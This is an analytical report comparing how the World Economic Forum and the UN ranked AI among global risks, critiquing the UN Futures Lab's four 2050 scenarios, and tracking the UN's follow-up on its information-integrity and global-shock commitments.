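| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI | Severity | Ten years | 5th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Severity | Two years | 33rd of 33 |
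| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | Severity | Ten years | 25th of 33 |

AI's rank depends heavily on the period considered. In the same survey, the same people moved the same AI item by 25 places when they looked ten years ahead instead of two. The UN's importance score covers the whole period up to 2050, so it can't show such a change.

The results on timing are easier to reconcile. In 2024, 42% of the UN's respondents expected serious harm from AI to begin in one to seven years. People who expect that could reasonably rate AI as a minor problem over the next two years and a major one over ten. The two surveys also agree about false information, which the Forum's respondents ranked second over two years and most of the UN's respondents considered a present harm.

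The two surveys also worded their items differently. The Forum has separate items for AI and for other frontier technologies, and its respondents ranked AI 20 places higher over a ten-year horizon. The UN combined the two into one item, "AI and Frontier Technologies". If the UN's respondents were equally unconcerned about the other technologies and considered them when answering, the combined item would have scored lower than AI alone. The effect could also be small, since many respondents probably thought mainly of AI.

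The two organisations also define a global risk differently. The World Economic Forum counts any risk that would harm a significant proportion of "global GDP, population or natural resources", so damage to the economy is enough. The UN asked about harm to a large portion of humanity. An AI-driven fall in stock markets that left most people's lives unchanged would clearly fit the Forum's definition, but might not fit the UN's.

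## How the UN turned the rankings into scenarios and commitments

The UN Futures Lab's four scenarios briefly describe how the world might develop between now and 2050. Each combines a different level of international cooperation with a crisis from the Global Vulnerabilities, and none is mainly about AI.

### How the Futures Lab built the scenarios

The Lab combined three established foresight methods with a computer model. According to the annex in which the United Nations describes the process, it started from the ten risks that respondents had connected most closely to other risks. It then used:

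- archetypes, which are standard patterns that accounts of the future tend to follow (here collapse, continuation, improvement and transformation);
- the Manoa method, which traces how one change leads to others, to work out cascades in which one risk causes or worsens the next;
- triggers, which are disruptive outlier events for which institutions may be least prepared;
- the University of Denver's International Futures model, which links long-term projections for 188 countries in a single simulation.

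A group of experts reviewed the results before the Lab finalised them.

The annex doesn't list the ten risks. The UN's ranking of risks by connection strength leaves out natural hazards and new pandemics, which lead two of the scenarios. The Lab may have used a different measure of connectedness. The UN web page *UN Global Risk Report scenarios* traces the scenarios to "the top 10 global risks". If that means the ten most important risks, it doesn't fit either, because new pandemics and cybersecurity breakdown aren't among them.

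According to the report, each scenario features a risk from one of the vulnerability clusters, which probably determined which risks would lead the scenarios. For the technological cluster, the Lab could have chosen AI, power concentration or cybersecurity breakdown. It gives no reason for choosing cybersecurity, though respondents had rated that risk slightly more important than the other two and thought institutions slightly less prepared for it. A cybersecurity breakdown is also easier to turn into a single dramatic event.

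To run each story through the Denver model, the modellers picked out its main drivers, matched them to variables in the model, and assumed how much each variable would change. A model used this way can show what follows from an assumption, such as how a given fall in trade would affect poverty, but not that weak cooperation would cause that fall.

Readers can't check the assumptions, because the UN printed only short versions of the scenarios, without the modelling results. Almost the only trace of the model is a footnote in the Breakthrough scenario, crediting it in connection with a claim that efficient energy technologies would limit global warming. The footnote gives no temperature, and the scenarios contain no dates or probabilities.

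### Four crises at four levels of cooperation

| Scenario | Cooperation | Leading risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Fragmented and collapsing | Natural hazards | Ice shelves collapse, the sea floods major coastal cities, and cooperation ends in total collapse |
| Status Quo | Unchanged and uncoordinated | Mis- and disinformation | A false video campaign turns countries against each other |
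| Progress | Improved | New pandemic | Countries share vaccines and information, but wealthier ones benefit most |
| Breakthrough | Strong and accelerating | Cybersecurity breakdown | Governments and companies end a global outage within hours |

The Lab's method is easiest to follow in Status Quo, where a false video eventually leads to more pollution:

1. International institutions haven't adapted to the 21st century, and they make decisions slowly.
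2. A convincing video campaign goes viral. It shows a country preparing for war against one of its allies.
3. The videos spread quickly in translation. Countries with little digital literacy and weak cybersecurity can't tell that they are fake, and growing distrust makes unrest and conflict more likely.
4. As such campaigns continue, they weaken cohesion within and between countries, rich and poor. Many governments cut off their digital, satellite and communication networks from those of other countries.
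5. Cyberattacks increase and damage both digital and physical infrastructure.
6. Governments now treat disinformation as a matter of national security, and a digital arms race intensifies. They invest heavily in frontier technologies, data centres and digital manufacturing.
7. These industries use more fossil fuels and rare earth minerals, which adds to pollution, electronic waste and shortages of resources.
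8. Further campaigns spread falsehoods about health and migration. Countries distrust the information they receive from each other, which makes them more vulnerable to a new pandemic.

A realistic forgery could plausibly damage relations between countries that already distrust each other. But the scenario doesn't explain why the accused government can't refute the videos, or how cutting off foreign networks would stop people inside the country from spreading falsehoods.

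The step from disinformation to pollution also has little visible support in the survey, since the UN's connection ranking doesn't list pollution as a main consequence of any risk. The Breakdown scenario fits the survey better, because respondents linked inaction on climate change to natural hazards, biodiversity decline, resource shortages and mass movement of people, and the scenario's events follow much the same path.

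### What AI does in the scenarios

In the Breakdown scenario, AI works well, but unequal access to it causes harm. Countries and companies that can monitor environmental changes with satellites and AI protect their people, then use their relative strength to make economic, political and security gains. Most other countries have no access to shared data and can't act in time.

In Progress and Breakthrough, AI is mainly an area for cooperation. In Progress, countries that worked together on the pandemic later improve data sharing, satellite imaging and AI, which helps make effective international governance of frontier technologies possible. Access remains uneven, and regulation lags behind. In Breakthrough, governments that have just fixed a global outage begin to collaborate on AI, quantum computing and advanced energy, which are then "safely integrated across sectors and regions". The scenario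 doesn't explain what makes these technologies safe or who checks that they are.

The Status Quo scenario never mentions AI, though its convincing fake videos and rush to build data centres may well suggest it. Because the scenario doesn't specify who made the videos or with what tools, it would be a mistake to cite it as the UN's scenario for AI-generated disinformation.

No scenario has AI as its leading risk, and none describes an AI system that escapes human control or a criminal group that uses AI to attack people. This gap is noticeable because more respondents expected AI to begin causing serious harm within one to seven years than expected the same of any other risk.

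### Whether the scenarios show that cooperation works

Outcomes improve across the scenarios as cooperation gets stronger, and the UN uses them to illustrate what better joint action could achieve. But each scenario involves a different crisis, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from cooperation. Engineers can often restore a failed network, but no amount of cooperation can put back a collapsed ice shelf, so Breakdown might end worse than Breakthrough even if governments cooperated equally well in both.

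A fairer comparison would show the same crisis under different levels of cooperation. The Lab could have described one pandemic twice, first with countries hoarding vaccines and then with countries sharing them. Covering all four crises at all four levels would have taken 16 scenarios, which is a lot for a report of this length. With only four, the Lab could still give each cluster of vulnerabilities its own scenario, which may be more useful to officials who want to discuss a range of emergencies.

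Even a fairer comparison would mainly show what its authors believe about cooperation, because they decide how each story ends. In the Lab's scenarios, stronger cooperation always leads to better results. In none of them do governments act together quickly and make a serious mistake, or barely cooperate and still cope. Breakthrough refers to "further evidence of the effectiveness of joint action", but this evidence consists of events the Lab made up.

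The UN replies that the scenarios "are not predictions of the future" and serve to connect perceptions, actions and possible outcomes. IISD repeated this caveat in its summary. The caveat is a good answer to anyone who doubts that the ice shelves will collapse by 2050, but it doesn't address the objection about the comparison, because a story can suggest that cooperation made the difference without predicting anything.

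The UN's own publicity was less precise. Dawn (2025) quoted Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of communications, telling leaders that they face "a stark choice: breakdown, or break through to a better tomorrow", which leaves out the two middle scenarios.

### Which remedies respondents preferred

The UN's case for joint action has firmer support in the survey, although this evidence also consists of opinions. For each of their five assigned risks, respondents chose up to two kinds of action that could best address it. Joint action by governments received 2,802 of the 9,963 mentions, and the next most popular option received 1,577. The 1,111 respondents could give at most 5,555 answers, one for each assigned risk, so at least half of the answers included joint government action. The UN notes on its page for the second report that respondents in 2026 still considered this the most effective response.

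Most of the 2024 respondents came from groups with formal ties to the UN, which may have increased support for this option. The question also covered only *who* should act. Someone who wanted mandatory safety tests for AI models could choose governments or companies, but had no way to mention the tests.

Respondents preferred different approaches for different risks. They thought joint action by governments was particularly effective against war, geopolitical tensions and weapons of mass destruction. They saw the most promise in governments working with companies on supply chain collapse and economic stagnation, and with civil society on the collapse of social cohesion. The UN gives no separate results for AI or for mis- and disinformation, where the role of technology companies would be especially interesting.

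### What stands in the way

Respondents also chose up to two barriers for each risk. Weak governance or coordination came first with 1,568 mentions, followed by a lack of political consensus (1,388) and a lack of trust and accountability (1,026). Many respondents thus looked to joint government action while seeing poor coordination and disagreement as the main obstacles. The UN listed inadequate funding and insufficient finance options separately, but their combined 1,043 mentions would rank third.

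A lack of communication pathways ranked 12th of the 13 named barriers overall, with 354 mentions, but it was one of the main barriers to dealing with mis- and disinformation, along with gaps in data and accountability. A lack of political consensus was a particularly strong barrier for war, inequalities, geopolitical tensions and mass movement of people.

If respondents are right, an agreement between governments would not be enough to deal with false information. For example, researchers would also need better data on what spreads and why, and someone would have to be held responsible for the damage.

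### Whether the UN kept its commitments

At the end of the 2024 report, António Guterres commits to creating a task team on information risks "immediately", finishing procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, and publishing a second risk report by December 2026. None of these commitments deals specifically with AI.

The task team was supposed to study how mis- and disinformation affect the UN's ability to carry out its mandates, assess the risks and develop responses. That is a narrower job than reducing false information in general. For instance, it would cover a rumour that keeps families away from a UN vaccination campaign, but not necessarily one that damages a company or a national election candidate.

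The UN doesn't appear to have announced that it set up the team. The closest evidence is *From Principles to Practice* (2025), an issue brief that its Department of Global Communications published two months after the risk report. The brief cites the report's call for the UN to strengthen its capacity and proposes a working model of "Research, Risk assessment and Response", the same three activities that Guterres had promised. Members of the department's information integrity team wrote the brief, and that team may be doing some of the promised work. However, the UN launched its Global Principles for Information Integrity in June 2024, so work in this area began before the commitment.

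The brief also connects AI and false information much more directly than the scenarios do. It warns that a wide range of people and groups use AI to produce false and hateful material on a large scale, and that the public increasingly relies on AI tools whose sources are unclear. It adds that these tools take material from news organisations without permission or payment, which weakens an alternative source of reliable information. Its recommendations include international regulation, AI literacy, support for independent media and technical safeguards.

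UN bodies have continued to work on misinformation. United Nations University's policy brief *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026) cites the first risk report and concludes that the UN "cannot solve" the problem but can offer a framework for dealing with it. It recommends extending the UN agencies' coalition on climate information to public health, elections and conflict prevention. In September 2026, Brazil, the UN Secretariat and two UN agencies held a meeting on practical solutions during the General Assembly's high-level week, according to Global Issues' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2026). These activities don't confirm that the UN created the task team.

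There is more evidence of progress on the procedures for complex global shocks, but none that the UN finished them. As of January 2026, the United Nations progress page for Action 54(a) of the Pact for the Future listed two completed steps. The UN had set up an internal task team, separate from the one on information risks, and written a short paper that mapped existing mechanisms and defined key concepts. The next step was to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025, which left little time to settle any disagreements before the December deadline.

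Some disagreement was likely. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, a memo on the more ambitious Emergency Platform written before the Summit of the Future, identified the authority to trigger a response and the commitment of resources as unresolved problems. It also called for a later review of what the UN counts as a complex global shock. Standard operating procedures are often internal documents, so the UN may have completed them without publishing them. The procedures would be the UN's most direct preparation for a crisis like the one in Breakthrough, where governments have only hours to respond.

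The second risk report came out in September 2026, ahead of its December deadline. Guterres had promised that it would track changes in perception and report progress in reducing global risks. The UN's list of key findings covers the changes in perception but not the progress.
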